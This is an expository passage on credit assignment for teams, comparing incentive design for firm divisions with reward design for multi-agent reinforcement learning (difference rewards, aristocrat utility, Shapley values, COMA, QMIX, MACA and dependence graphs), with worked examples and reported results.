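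Here d₁ and d₂ are the two divisions' decisions, and θ₁ is the decision that would best suit division 1's region, which only its manager knows. The first term is the loss when d₁ differs from θ₁, and the second is the loss when d₁ differs from d₂. A larger δ makes coordination more important. Division 2's profit has the same form.

Each manager gives weight λ to their own division's profit and 1 − λ to the other's. For two equal divisions, this corresponds to an own-unit weight of 2λ − 1, so a λ of 0.5 is a firm-wide reward and a λ of 1 is a unit-level reward. The managers can report to headquarters, which makes both decisions, or they can talk to each other and each make their own decision.

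The table shows what a manager wants the listener to believe when the best local decision is 10 and the average across possible conditions is 0.

| Weight on own division, λ | Importance of coordination, δ | Belief wanted at headquarters | Belief wanted in the other division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Any above zero | 10 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 12.9 | 17.4 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 14.2 | 15.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 15 | 30 |
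| 1 | 4 | 18 | 22.5 |

A manager exaggerates local conditions to headquarters because headquarters will compromise between the divisions, and exaggerates to the other manager to pull that manager's decision closer. Listeners expect this, so in equilibrium a manager can credibly convey only a range, and the ranges widen as local conditions become more extreme. Headquarters always learns more than the other division does, but the difference shrinks as coordination becomes more important. This is because headquarters pays less attention to local conditions, which leads managers to exaggerate more to it, while managers who need to match each other's decisions have more reason to listen to each other.

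Alonso and colleagues conclude that divisions should make their own decisions if λ is no higher than 17/28 (an own-unit weight of about 0.21), however important coordination is. Central control is better only when managers are more biased than this and coordination matters enough. The limit depends on the divisions being equal and deciding at the same time. If one decides first, central control is better at any level of bias once coordination is important enough.

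The model takes the managers' bias as given. If effort did not matter, the firm would set λ to 0.5, and both arrangements would work perfectly.

Two companies' histories fit this account. Before 1918, General Motors paid division managers a share of their own division's profit, regardless of what the corporation earned. It later introduced a bonus plan that also rewarded contributions to the corporation as a whole. Alfred Sloan, its long-time president, considered the plan almost as important to decentralization as the company's system of coordination. In the 1990s, BP split its oil and gas exploration business into almost 50 units. The unit leaders at first concentrated on their own results, and BP then began to reward and promote these leaders partly for helping other units.

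Both companies also set up groups where managers could exchange information, so the cases don't show how much of the improvement came from the change in rewards. General Motors also may not have solved the problem permanently. Baldenius cites a comparison by Argyres in which strong incentives at General Motors hindered coordination between divisions, while weaker ones at IBM helped it.

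## Difference rewards: aligned with the whole and still learnable

A designer of software agents has more freedom than a head office, because the agents need no wage and the designer can give each one any reward a computer can calculate. But the agents learn from noisy experience, so a reward must also make good actions easy to recognize. In the late 1990s, David Wolpert, Kagan Tumer and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center began developing a theory of how to choose rewards for such groups, which they called collectives.

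In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert give three conditions a collective must meet to perform well. Its agents must be able to find actions that score well on their own rewards, those actions must also be good for the whole, and the combinations of actions at which no agent can improve the whole by itself must be good ones. They choose rewards to meet the first two conditions and leave the third to other methods.

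### Factoredness

Let z be the joint action of all the agents, G(z) the performance of the whole (V in the NK model) and gᵢ the reward of agent i. The reward gᵢ is factored if, for any two joint actions z and z′ that differ only in what agent i does,

sign[gᵢ(z) − gᵢ(z′)] = sign[G(z) − G(z′)].

*COSAC* (2026), a paper on teams whose members act in turn, states the condition in this form. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) gave an equivalent condition in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*. A firm-wide reward is factored because gᵢ and G are the same.

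The condition covers only changes that agent i makes. If another agent breaks down, an agent that can do the same job becomes more valuable, and a reward for its contribution may rise while the performance of the whole falls. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* therefore isn't quite right when it describes a factored reward more loosely, as one whose increases always benefit the system.

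Few rewards based on a unit's own results are perfectly factored, so Agogino and Tumer (2005), in *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains*, measure a degree of factoredness. It is the share of alternatives z′, again differing from z only in agent i's action, for which

[gᵢ(z) − gᵢ(z′)] × [G(z) − G(z′)] > 0.

In the six-decision example, the unit-level reward has a degree of factoredness of 7/8 for both units, counting only one-decision switches and averaging over all 64 combinations. Yet unit B misjudges half of its possible switches of decision 3, and one of those errors leads it to abandon the best combination. A high average therefore doesn't rule out errors with important consequences.

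### Learnability

A reward is learnable if it responds strongly to the agent's own action and weakly to everyone else's. Agogino and Tumer compare two joint actions z and z′ and calculate

L = |gᵢ(z) − gᵢ(z with agent i's action taken from z′)| / |gᵢ(z) − gᵢ(z with all the other actions taken from z′)|.

L is then averaged over many alternatives z′. If the reward depends only on the agent's own action, the denominator is zero and learnability is infinite.

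According to Tumer and Wolpert, a collective cannot in general have rewards that are both factored and infinitely learnable for every agent. The six-decision example shows why. Unit A controls decision 2 and unit B controls decision 3. With decision 1 off, switching decision 2 on raises firm performance by 0.01 if decision 3 is on, but lowers it by 0.075 if decision 3 is off. A reward for A that ignored B's action would rank A's two options the same way in both cases, so it would be wrong in one of them.

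### How noise grows with the number of agents

The firm-wide reward avoids such errors, but it also includes everything that the other agents do. Suppose performance is the sum of n separate contributions,

G = X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ,

which fluctuate independently, each with variance σ². One of agent i's actions adds δ more to Xᵢ than another, and the agent tries each action m times to find out which is better. Because the contributions are independent, their variances add up, so a single observation of G has variance nσ². The average over m trials has variance nσ²/m, and the difference between the two averages has variance 2nσ²/m. If the agent wants δ to be at least twice the standard deviation of that difference, it needs

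m ≥ 8nσ²/δ².

An agent that observed Xᵢ alone would need only 8σ²/δ² trials of each action. When δ equals σ, that is 8 trials, compared with 800 for an agent that shares a reward with 99 others. Rewarding the average contribution instead of the sum doesn't help, because it shrinks the signal as much as the noise. The agents can learn from the same trials, so the whole team needs about n times as many as an agent that observes Xᵢ alone, and doesn't have to repeat them for each agent.

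The calculation also assumes that the other agents' behaviour is random but steady. If they are learning too, an action that worked earlier may not work now. Tumer and Wolpert's agents therefore gave more weight to recent trials, but this meant that each estimate relied on fewer observations.

Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, compare the shared reward to stock options. Options align an employee's interests with the company's, but they usually work better in small companies, because in a large one the employee can hardly see their work's effect on the share price. This is a different problem from free-riding, because an employee who received the company's entire gain would have every reason to work but might still not know which work had produced it.

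Learning from a total is slow even without random noise. Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, consider n agents that each have one right action and one wrong one. After each trial, a learning algorithm sees only the share of agents that chose correctly, which can take n + 1 values. A series of m trials can therefore produce at most (n + 1)^m different records, while the number of possible answers is 2ⁿ. To come within 5% of the best performance, any algorithm needs at least

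(0.32n − 1.4) / ln(n + 1)

trials in the worst case. For a city with 100,000 traffic lights and one trial a day, that is about 2,800 days, and Bagnell and Ng suggest that the real figure could be nearer 100,000.

If the algorithm can see every agent's own result, the number of trials it needs grows only with the logarithm of n, provided each agent directly affects only a few neighbours. The algorithm in the proof uses all the local results to build a model of the system and then chooses the actions that are best for the total, so the proof doesn't quite support unit-level rewards. Bagnell and Ng also tested agents that learned only from rewards in their own neighbourhood, on a simulated network of computers that needed restarting. These agents learned much faster than agents with a global reward, and the number of examples they needed hardly changed as the network grew to more than 100 agents,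 but they were not guaranteed to reach the best joint behaviour.

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

The difference reward keeps the alignment of the firm-wide reward and removes much of its noise. It is the performance of the whole minus what performance would have been if agent i had taken a fixed default action cᵢ and everyone else had done the same as before:

Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ).

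Here z₋ᵢ stands for the actions of all the other agents. To see that the reward is factored, compare two actions a and b while the others stay fixed:

Dᵢ(a) − Dᵢ(b) = [G(z₋ᵢ, a) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ)] − [G(z₋ᵢ, b) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ)] = G(z₋ᵢ, a) − G(z₋ᵢ, b).

The second term of the reward doesn't depend on what agent i does, so it drops out. The agent's reward therefore changes by exactly as much as the performance of the whole. (The fixed amount in Groves and Loeb's payments to divisions drops out for the same reason.)

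In the six-decision example, B's switch at 001000 turns decision 3 off, which helps B but harms the firm. The table gives B's difference reward before and after the switch, with three defaults for decisions 3 to 6.

| B's default | Difference reward at 001000 | Difference reward at 000000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0.027 | 0 | −0.027 |
| 1000 | 0 | −0.027 | −0.027 |
| 1111 | 0.178 | 0.152 | −0.027 |

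The default changes the level of the reward but not the effect of the switch, so B leaves decision 3 on in every case.

How much noise the subtraction removes depends on the interactions. If performance is a sum of separate contributions, the other agents' contributions appear in both terms and cancel completely. In general, only the contributions that agent i cannot affect cancel. Unit A has no effect on the contributions of decisions 4 to 6, but B can change firm performance by up to 0.20 by resetting those decisions, more than A can ever achieve with its own. A difference reward removes these swings from A's reward but keeps the effects of decision 3, which A needs to know about.

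In a fully connected landscape, no part of firm performance cancels out of a difference reward. Suppose each manager controls one yes-or-no decision and the others vary at random, so that firm performance has variance s². After m trials of each setting, the difference between a manager's average shared rewards for "yes" and "no" has variance 2s²/m. If the manager instead receives a difference reward with "no" as the default, the reward for "no" is always zero. The reward for "yes" is the difference between two unrelated performance values, which has variance 2s², so the comparison again has variance 2s²/m. The manager therefore learns no faster than with the shared reward. Difference rewards help most when each agent affects a small part of the whole and least when coordination is hardest.

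### Wonderful life and aristocrat utilities

Wolpert and colleagues called their version the wonderful life utility, after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. The utility replaces the agent's action with a fixed value, often a null action that amounts to removing the agent.

Wolpert and Tumer later looked for the baseline that would make the reward easiest to learn from. Under some approximations, it is the average performance over all the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by the probability pᵢ(a) that it takes each one:

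AUᵢ(z) = G(z) − Σₐ pᵢ(a) × G(z₋ᵢ, a).

This reward is called the aristocrat utility because it compares the agent's actual action with its average one. In the fully connected case above, a manager who tries "yes" and "no" equally often would receive plus or minus half the difference between the two performance values. The comparison then has variance s²/m, so the manager needs half as many trials as under a shared reward.

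The aristocrat utility's baseline depends on how often the agent takes each action. Once the agent starts to learn from the reward, those frequencies change, and the reward is no longer the aristocrat utility for its new behaviour. To deal with this circularity in practice, Wolpert and Tumer use a wonderful life utility with the agent's average action as the default. For an agent with three possible moves, the default would be one third of each, which the agent could never do. This works if performance varies smoothly enough to give such a mixture a sensible value, but it would be hard to apply to a decision like whether to launch a product.

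### The early experiments

#### Choosing a night at the bar

The 1999 paper tested the idea on a version of the El Farol bar problem, in which a night out is worth less if the bar is too empty or too full. Every week, each of 168 agents chose one of seven nights. A night with x guests was worth x·e^(−x/6) to the whole group, which is largest when x is 6. At six guests a night, the bar would take only 42 agents a week, a quarter of the total.

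The group does best when six agents attend on each of six nights and the other 132 crowd into the seventh, which is then worth almost nothing. If each agent received an equal share of its own night's value, an agent in the crowd would get almost nothing but could get 0.31 by joining a night with six guests. It would therefore move, and others would do the same until the nights were equally crowded. A difference reward stops this, because a seventh guest lowers the night's total value by about 0.03, while staying in the crowd has almost no effect on the group's total.

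The simulated agents behaved this way. After 2,000 weeks of a typical run, the average value to the group was 13.05 with difference rewards, 6.01 with a shared reward and 3.25 with equal shares of each night's value. Difference rewards and the shared reward both eventually led to the best outcome, but the shared reward took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long. When only one night had any value, the shared reward took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as difference rewards. Performance under equal shares got worse as the agents learned.

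#### Selecting imperfect devices

Tumer and Wolpert next gave each agent one faulty measuring device and let it decide whether to include that device in a set. The aim was a set whose errors averaged out as close to zero as possible. With 100 agents and 200 steps, agents with the aristocrat utility did best, and those with the shared reward had difficulty learning anything. A simple search that tried new sets and kept any improvement came in between. With 1,000 agents, those using the aristocrat utility beat that search by a factor of about twenty.

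#### Rovers

Agogino and Tumer simulated 30 rovers exploring an area with points of interest. Only the closest rover's observation of each point counted toward the team's result. Suppose the closest rover's observation of a point is worth 10 and the next closest rover's is worth 8. A local reward gives them 10 and 8, as if each were alone. A difference reward gives the closest rover 2, the amount the team would lose without it, and the other rover 0.

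When the points stayed in the same places, rovers with the local reward learned quickly but stopped improving at mediocre results. Those with the shared reward learned slowly but eventually overtook them, and those with the difference reward did very well. When 100 points moved to new places in every episode, the shared reward hardly worked. Rovers with the local reward got worse with training because they were learning to do the wrong thing.

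Agogino and Tumer also tested a difference reward for rovers that could see only other rovers within one step's travel, an area less than 3% of the whole. This reward was not perfectly factored, but with fixed points it produced better results than the full version, apparently because it was easier to learn from near the points of interest. With moving points, the full version was better. A fully aligned reward can therefore do worse than a less aligned one that is easier to learn from, just as a firm with inaccurate accounts may do better by putting some weight on each unit's own results.

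#### Air traffic

Tumer and Agogino (2007), in *Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management*, used a simulator developed by NASA and also used by the US aviation authorities. Each agent controlled a fixed point on the aircraft's routes and set how far apart planes had to stay as they passed it. Greater distances relieved congestion further on but caused delays. The table shows the combined penalty for congestion and delay (lower is better) with 300 aircraft, 20 agents and two congested areas.

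| Reward or method | Simulations of the traffic | Learning steps | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact difference reward | 44,100 | 2,100 | 220 |
| Estimated difference reward | 2,100 | 2,100 | 233 |
| Exact difference reward | 2,100 | 100 | 277 |
| Shared reward | 2,100 | 2,100 | 413 |
| Best of many random policies | 2,100 | 2,100 | 639 |

An exact difference reward for 20 agents requires 21 simulations at every step, one of what happened and one for each agent's default. When the total number of simulations was held equal, agents with this reward had a twentieth as many steps but still had a penalty a third lower than agents with the shared reward. Estimating the defaults from past traffic counts worked even better for the same amount of computation. The ranking was similar with 50 agents. According to a summary by Oregon State University, individual rewards of this kind reduced congestion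 by up to 80% compared with a global reward in later simulations that included real historical traffic around Chicago and New York.

One small group of researchers ran all these experiments, mostly with very simple learning algorithms, so the sizes of the gains may not carry over to other agents. But the shared reward did worse in four quite different problems, and its disadvantage grew with the number of agents in the bar experiments, as the noise calculation predicts.

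### What the designer has to know

Calculating a difference reward requires working out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. That is easy in a simulator, and sometimes it takes little information. An agent in the bar problem needs to know only how many others came on the same night, whereas the shared reward requires the attendance on all seven nights. A rover, however, may need to know where every other rover is. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey of the field, points out that outside applications such as air traffic, it may be impossible to define what the system would do with one agent removed. Companies have the same difficulty. Sony's accounts, for example, don't show what the company would have earned if its electronics division had left out the copy restrictions. Algorithms can learn to estimate the missing values from experience.

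The default can cause a more serious error if other agents react to an agent's actions. In the invented Sony example, suppose the electronics division decides first and the record label always copies it. The electronics division's default is no restriction.

If the division leaves copying free, so does the label. Performance is 0.8, and the division's difference reward is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. If the division restricts copying, so does the label, and performance is 0.6. A baseline that changes only the division's action then has only the label restricting copying, where performance is at most 0.4, so the division's reward is at least 0.2. The division therefore chooses to restrict copying, although this lowers the firm's performance by 0.2. The proof of factoredness doesn't apply because it assumes the other agents' actions stay fixed, but here the division's choice changes the label's action and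 therefore the baseline.

Wolpert and colleagues avoid this by resetting everything the agent's action affects, which they call its effect set. Resetting the label's response as well gives a baseline of 0.8, so restricting copying earns −0.2. For teams that act in turn, *COSAC* instead subtracts a baseline that depends only on what earlier agents have done. Later reactions cannot change this baseline, so the agent's incentives remain correct.

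### Credits that add up

Difference rewards don't generally add up to the performance of the whole. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives an example with three agents. All three together produce 14, the first two produce 11, and either of them with the third produces 8. Without the first agent, output would fall from 14 to 8, so its difference reward is 6. The second agent also gets 6 and the third gets 3, so the rewards total 15, one more than the agents produce.

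The extra 1 arises because the agents make one another more productive, so more than one of them gets credit for the same gain. The total can also be too small. If two rovers are equally close to a rock, the team loses nothing if only one leaves, so neither gets any credit for observing it.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a team's total output among its agents so that their shares sum to the total. If the agents join the team one at a time, each gets credit for the output it adds when it arrives. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of arrival.

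| Agent | Credit if it arrives first | Second | Last | Shapley value | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 5.67 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 5.67 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2.67 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 14 | 15 |

When the default is the agent's absence, the difference reward is what the agent adds by joining after all the others. The Shapley value is the only rule that always divides up exactly the total, gives interchangeable agents equal credit, gives nothing to an agent that never makes a difference, and adds up across separate tasks. But it requires a comparison for every possible group of other agents, or 2^(n−1) comparisons for each agent. With 20 agents, that is 524,288 comparisons per agent, while the difference reward needs one.

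Rewards that add up to the total can also be misaligned with firm performance. In the six-decision example, suppose each unit's default is to set all its decisions to 0. At 001000, unit A could raise firm performance by 0.01 by switching decision 2 on. A's Shapley value averages that gain with the effect of the same switch if B were at its default. Decision 3 would then be off, and the switch would lower performance by 0.075. A's reward therefore falls by about 0.03, so A refuses a change that would help the firm. The equal shares in the bar problem also added up to the group's total, and they led to the worst result of the three rewards.

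Gopalakrishnan (2013) notes that in games where agents share the costs or revenues of the resources they choose, both Shapley shares and marginal contributions guarantee that a stable outcome exists. Only Shapley shares balance the budget, meaning that they add up to exactly the total being divided. However, a stable outcome under Shapley shares need not be a local peak of firm performance. A balanced budget matters to a firm dividing real money among its managers, but much less to a designer of learning agents, who uses rewards only to make agents repeat some actions more often.

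### The same local peaks

When one agent changes its decision, its difference reward changes by exactly as much as the performance of the whole, so the agent would accept the same changes under a difference reward as under a firm-wide one. Garrido-Merchán proves that the two rewards also have the same pure Nash equilibria. If agents judge changes accurately, replacing one reward with the other therefore doesn't affect where they can stop or which steps can take them there.

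In the six-decision example, a firm at 111101 would still be stuck, because its first step toward the best combination would lower both firm performance and B's difference reward. A difference reward also doesn't stop agents from making conflicting changes at the same time. The two managers who kept switching together at 010000 would still have the same reasons to switch.

The limitation is most obvious in tasks that need several agents at once. Suppose three rovers must observe a rock together, and each independently visits it in one trial out of ten. All three meet there, on average, once in a thousand trials. Until they do, a rover that visits the rock gets a difference reward of zero, just as if it had stayed away. Zerbel and Tumer note in *The Power of Suggestion* that rewards tailored to each agent give it more feedback in such tasks, but still rely on the agents finding good joint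 actions by chance.

A clearer reward may even narrow the search. Agents that learn from a noisy shared reward often mistake a harmful action for a helpful one. These mistakes can occasionally move the team off a low peak, as errors of judgement can in Wall's simulated firms. Difference rewards prevent some of these mistakes, so the designer may have to add exploration in another way. Simulated annealing does this by sometimes accepting a worse combination, less often as the search goes on. Wolpert and Tumer report that combining their rewards with this kind of search beat simulated annealing alone by more than two orders of magnitude, but this comparison doesn't show how much the added exploration contributed.

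## Learning each agent's credit from a shared reward

A difference reward requires replaying the same moment with one action changed. Outside a simulator, a designer often cannot do this and sees only one reward for the whole team, so a learning algorithm has to estimate each agent's credit from experience.

During training, most such algorithms use a central program that sees every agent's observations and actions. After training, each agent acts alone on what it can observe. The central program usually estimates a value Q(s, z), the total future reward the team can expect if it takes joint action z in situation s and then behaves as usual. In this total, a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, where γ is slightly below 1.

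*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes problems with two simpler approaches. If each agent learns separately from the team reward, it gets credit for things its teammates did out of its sight. If one program learns to control the whole team, some agents can become "lazy". For example, in a football team rewarded for goals, a weak player's shots usually turn out worse than a strong player's, so the weak player learns not to shoot and never improves.

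### Comparing an action with its alternatives

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, introduced a method called COMA that learns the comparison a difference reward makes. A central network, the critic, estimates Q from the shared reward. COMA then holds the other agents' actions fixed and subtracts the average value of the actions agent i might have taken, weighted by their probabilities pᵢ(a):

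Aᵢ(s, z) = Q(s, z) − Σₐ pᵢ(a) × Q(s, z₋ᵢ, a).

The agent becomes more likely to repeat actions for which Aᵢ is positive. Aᵢ is the aristocrat utility with a learned value in place of known performance, so it needs no default action or extra simulations.

COMA also avoids the aristocrat utility's circularity. The agent adjusts its probabilities in the direction ∇log pᵢ(a), multiplied by the credit for action a. A baseline b that doesn't depend on the agent's own action therefore contributes, on average,

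Σₐ pᵢ(a) × ∇log pᵢ(a) × b = b × ∇Σₐ pᵢ(a) = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. As *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, any baseline with this property will do. It can reduce the noise without changing what the agent learns on average.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on battles in the video game StarCraft, where each agent controlled one unit and saw only its surroundings. COMA beat similar methods, and its best agents were competitive with controllers that saw the whole battlefield. COMA did much worse in later tests. Zhao and Xie (2025), in *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that it won at most 7% of battles in each of 11 StarCraft tasks. MAPPO, which gives all agents the same credit for a joint action, won between 40% and almost 100%.

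### Comparing rewards instead of values

One possible weakness of COMA is its critic. The critic learns partly from its own predictions of later rewards, which keep changing. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, proposed Dr.Reinforce, which makes the comparison with the immediate reward R:

Dᵢ(s, z) = R(s, z) − Σₐ pᵢ(a) × R(s, z₋ᵢ, a).

The agent learns from the discounted sum of these differences over the rest of the episode. If the designer doesn't know R, a network can learn to predict it from the rewards the team receives, which are fixed targets.

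Castellini and colleagues tested teams that had to spread out over landmarks or chase a randomly moving prey on a 10 × 10 grid. With the true reward function, Dr.Reinforce learned good behaviour at every team size. With a learned reward function, it did as well with three agents but fell behind in larger landmark teams, where it predicted rewards poorly for combinations it had rarely seen. This version still outperformed COMA. In the chase with five or eight agents, COMA did worse than agents that learned separately from the shared reward.

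However, Dr.Reinforce can miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent can open a door now, and the team earns 1 at the next step if the door is open, whatever the agents do then. The difference at the first step is zero because opening the door earns nothing immediately. The difference at the next step is also zero because the agent's action then doesn't affect the reward. If the agent opened the door half the time, COMA would give it a credit of 0.5 for opening it, because Q includes the later reward.

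The convergence proof for Dr.Reinforce does not account for this problem. It treats the baselines at later steps as independent of the agent's current action, although that action affects the later situations. Each later difference averages zero under the agent's own behaviour, so the expected update depends only on the immediate reward. The landmark task largely hides the problem because moving toward an uncovered landmark usually raises the reward at once.

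### Splitting the team's value

Sunehag and colleagues took another approach, value-decomposition networks (VDN), which represent the team's value as a sum:

Q(s, z) ≈ Q₁(a₁) + Q₂(a₂) + … + Qₙ(aₙ).

Each part depends only on one agent's observations and action. Training adjusts the parts so that their sum fits the shared reward, and nobody has to specify what each agent contributed. The agents can then act separately, because the sum is highest when each agent chooses the action with the highest Qᵢ.

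*QMIX* (2018) showed that the agents can still choose separately with a more flexible combination. In the notation of *Weighted QMIX* (2020), it is

Q(s, z) = f_s(Q₁, …, Qₙ), with ∂f_s/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0.

The mixing function f_s can vary with the situation, but raising one agent's estimated value must never lower the total. A longer account, *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), compares the mixing network to a manager that coordinates learning. The manager needs only each agent's estimated values and sends corrections back to the agents.

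Neither method can represent the invented Sony example, in which two divisions decide at the same time whether to restrict copying. Performance is 0.4 if only the players restrict it and 0.3 if only the discs do. A sum would require performance in the two matched combinations to add up to the same total as in the two mismatched ones, but the totals are 1.4 and 0.7. QMIX would require each division to rank its options in the same order whatever the other did, but restricting copying on the players raises performance if the discs restrict it too and lowers performance if they don't.

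The table shows the closest sum, measured by squared error, for two patterns of past trials.

| Players | Discs | True value | Closest sum, each restricts half the time | Closest sum, each restricts three times in four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Restrict | 0.6 | 0.425 | 0.556 |
| Restrict | Free | 0.4 | 0.575 | 0.531 |
| Free | Restrict | 0.3 | 0.475 | 0.431 |
| Free | Free | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.406 |

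If the divisions have tried every combination equally often, the sum leads them to the best one, even though its estimates are wrong. If they have mostly restricted copying, the sum ranks the best combination last, and they stay on the local peak at 0.6. The closest fit that QMIX allows also leads them to the best combination when trials are equal. When they have mostly restricted copying, it leads the player division to restrict copying and the disc division not to, which gives a performance of only 0.4.

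If there are no ties, any set of values that QMIX can represent exactly has one local peak in each situation, because each agent's best action stays best whatever the others do. A fully connected problem with six decisions has about nine local peaks on average.

The more flexible method did not always do better in practice. Zhao and Xie tested both ways of splitting the value within the same learning algorithm. Teams trained with the sum won more battles in all four StarCraft tasks with identical units, while teams trained with the QMIX version won more in all seven with mixed units. In one task with five identical units, the win rate was 67% with the sum and 25% with the QMIX version. In one with two types of unit, it was less than 1% with the sum and 98% with the QMIX version.

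### Credit for groups that must act together

COMA varies one agent's action at a time, while MAPPO compares the joint action with the whole team's usual behaviour. Zhao and Xie's own method, MACA, also considers groups in between. Suppose three agents must lift a fridge together to earn 1, each lifts half the time, and a fourth agent does nothing. When all three lift, the methods give the following credit:

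| Actions that vary in the comparison | Credit for each lifter | Credit for the idle agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 0.5 | 0 |
| The whole team's | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| The lifters' for a lifter, its own for the idle agent | 0.875 | 0 |

The whole-team comparison rewards successful cooperation more strongly but also rewards the idle agent. Choosing the right group avoids rewarding the idle agent, but an algorithm has to discover which agents belong together. MACA infers these groups from the critic's attention weights, which indicate how strongly the critic links the agents' observations. It then takes a weighted average of three baselines, one for the agent alone, one for its linked group and one for the whole team. The baseline weights can change with the situation, and a separate search adjusts them to improve the team's results.

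On six StarCraft tasks with more randomness, MACA won between 63% and 79% of battles, while the best alternative in each task won between 40% and 61%. Zhao and Xie also removed parts of the method in two tasks:

| Baselines used | Win rate, 5 units against 6 | Win rate, 10 mixed units against 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 87.0% | 75.8% |
| Group and whole team | 78.1% | 61.9% |
| Agent and whole team | 75.0% | 52.5% |
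| Agent and group | 70.0% | 65.0% |
| Whole team only | 79.2% | 55.8% |
| Group only | 70.6% | 59.2% |
| Agent only | 0.9% | 0.3% |

The single-agent baseline almost never won alone, but adding it to the other two raised the win rate by 9 and 14 points. All seven versions used the same kind of critic, so its design doesn't explain these differences. Each result averages only five training runs, and some of the smaller gaps in the second task could be due to chance.

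### Local rewards and a graph of who affects whom

Sometimes a team's reward is the sum of rewards that the designer can already attribute to individual agents. For this case, Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, keep the local rewards separate and use a graph to decide which ones each agent should learn from. Summing them first would discard information that helps identify each agent's contribution.

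An arrow from agent j to agent i means that j can affect i's next situation. Effects can also travel through other agents, so let T_ji be the number of steps before an action by j could first reach i. The credit for j's current action is then

Σᵢ Σ_(k ≥ T_ji) γ^k × rᵢ(k),

where rᵢ(k) is agent i's reward k steps later. Agent j counts all its own rewards but ignores another agent's rewards until its action could have affected them. If the graph has no arrows, every agent learns only from its local reward. If every agent affects every other, the method becomes ordinary learning from the shared reward.

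Leaving out irrelevant rewards reduces noise. Le and Ta derive an upper limit on the number of samples needed, which is lower than the limit with the shared reward by a factor of Γ/N². Here N is the number of agents, and Γ is roughly the sum of γ^(T_ji) over all pairs of agents, including each agent paired with itself. For ten agents that never affect one another, Γ is 10, so the limit is a tenth as high as with the shared reward.

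Like an organization's working decomposition, the graph determines whose results count when a unit judges its actions. Unlike a decomposition, which draws one fixed boundary around each unit, the graph can give every agent a different set of relevant neighbours, change from moment to moment, and allow for one-way influence.

Mistakes have similar consequences too. A missing arrow removes a real effect from an agent's reward. In the six-decision example, a graph that left out unit B's effect on unit A would lead B to switch decision 3 off and abandon the best combination, as it does under a unit-level reward. An unnecessary arrow adds noise but doesn't distort the reward, just as making a unit larger than necessary doesn't distort its reward. Le and Ta prove that the error in the learning signal is at most proportional to how badly the graph misrepresents agents' effects on one another, so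 leaving out weak effects does little harm.

When the graph is unknown, the method learns one by predicting agent j's action. If knowing agent i's situation before and after the action reduces the uncertainty about j's action by more than a tenth, the method adds an arrow from j to i. In case it misses an arrow, it gives apparently unrelated rewards 5% of their normal weight instead of dropping them.

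Le and Ta tested this on a foraging game in which agents of different strengths collect food, some of which needs several agents. They used MAPPO and a similar algorithm, IPPO, in which each agent has its own critic. The scores are averages over the middle half of runs, and the maximum is 1.

| Algorithm | Local rewards | Shared reward | Learned graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
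| MAPPO | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

These averages combine two versions of the game in which local rewards had opposite results. In three ordinary scenarios, agents that collected food together each received a reward based on their strength, and local rewards consistently worked better than the shared reward. In the other three, at least two agents had to cooperate to collect food, but only the strongest received a reward. Local rewards failed in two of these because the weaker agents had no reason to help. The learned graph stayed competitive in all six scenarios.

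In a navigation task where Le and Ta supplied the correct graph, agents trained on the shared reward performed well in small teams but worse as teams grew. Performance declined less with local rewards. In a simplified StarCraft, local rewards credited each agent for the damage it caused, which could encourage agents to steal kills from teammates. With MAPPO, local rewards did worse than the shared reward in a battle of 25 units against 30 but better in another scenario. The learned graph brought no overall improvement in this game. Le and Ta warn that the graph may miss effects that depend on where agents are rather than on what they do.

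### Intermediate rewards and who receives them

If a team is rewarded only for finishing a long task, it may rarely receive a reward to learn from. In *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2026) gave each agent its own task in a building where doors opened only while an agent stood on a button. The team received a reward only if every agent finished. With this reward alone, all the versions they trained reached only poor solutions.

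Paying agents only for their own tasks would have discouraged them from opening doors for each other. Yalcinkaya and colleagues kept the team reward and added

γ × Φᵢ(after) − Φᵢ(before)

at each step, where Φᵢ is 1 once agent i has finished its task and 0 until then. Finishing brings a bonus of γ, but every later step costs 1 − γ. If the episode never ended, these costs would exactly cancel the bonus, so the agent would get an earlier signal without a lasting reason to put its own task first. In a finite episode, part of the bonus remains. The agents learned to cooperate anyway, and one with no task of its own opened a door so that its partner could take a shorter route.

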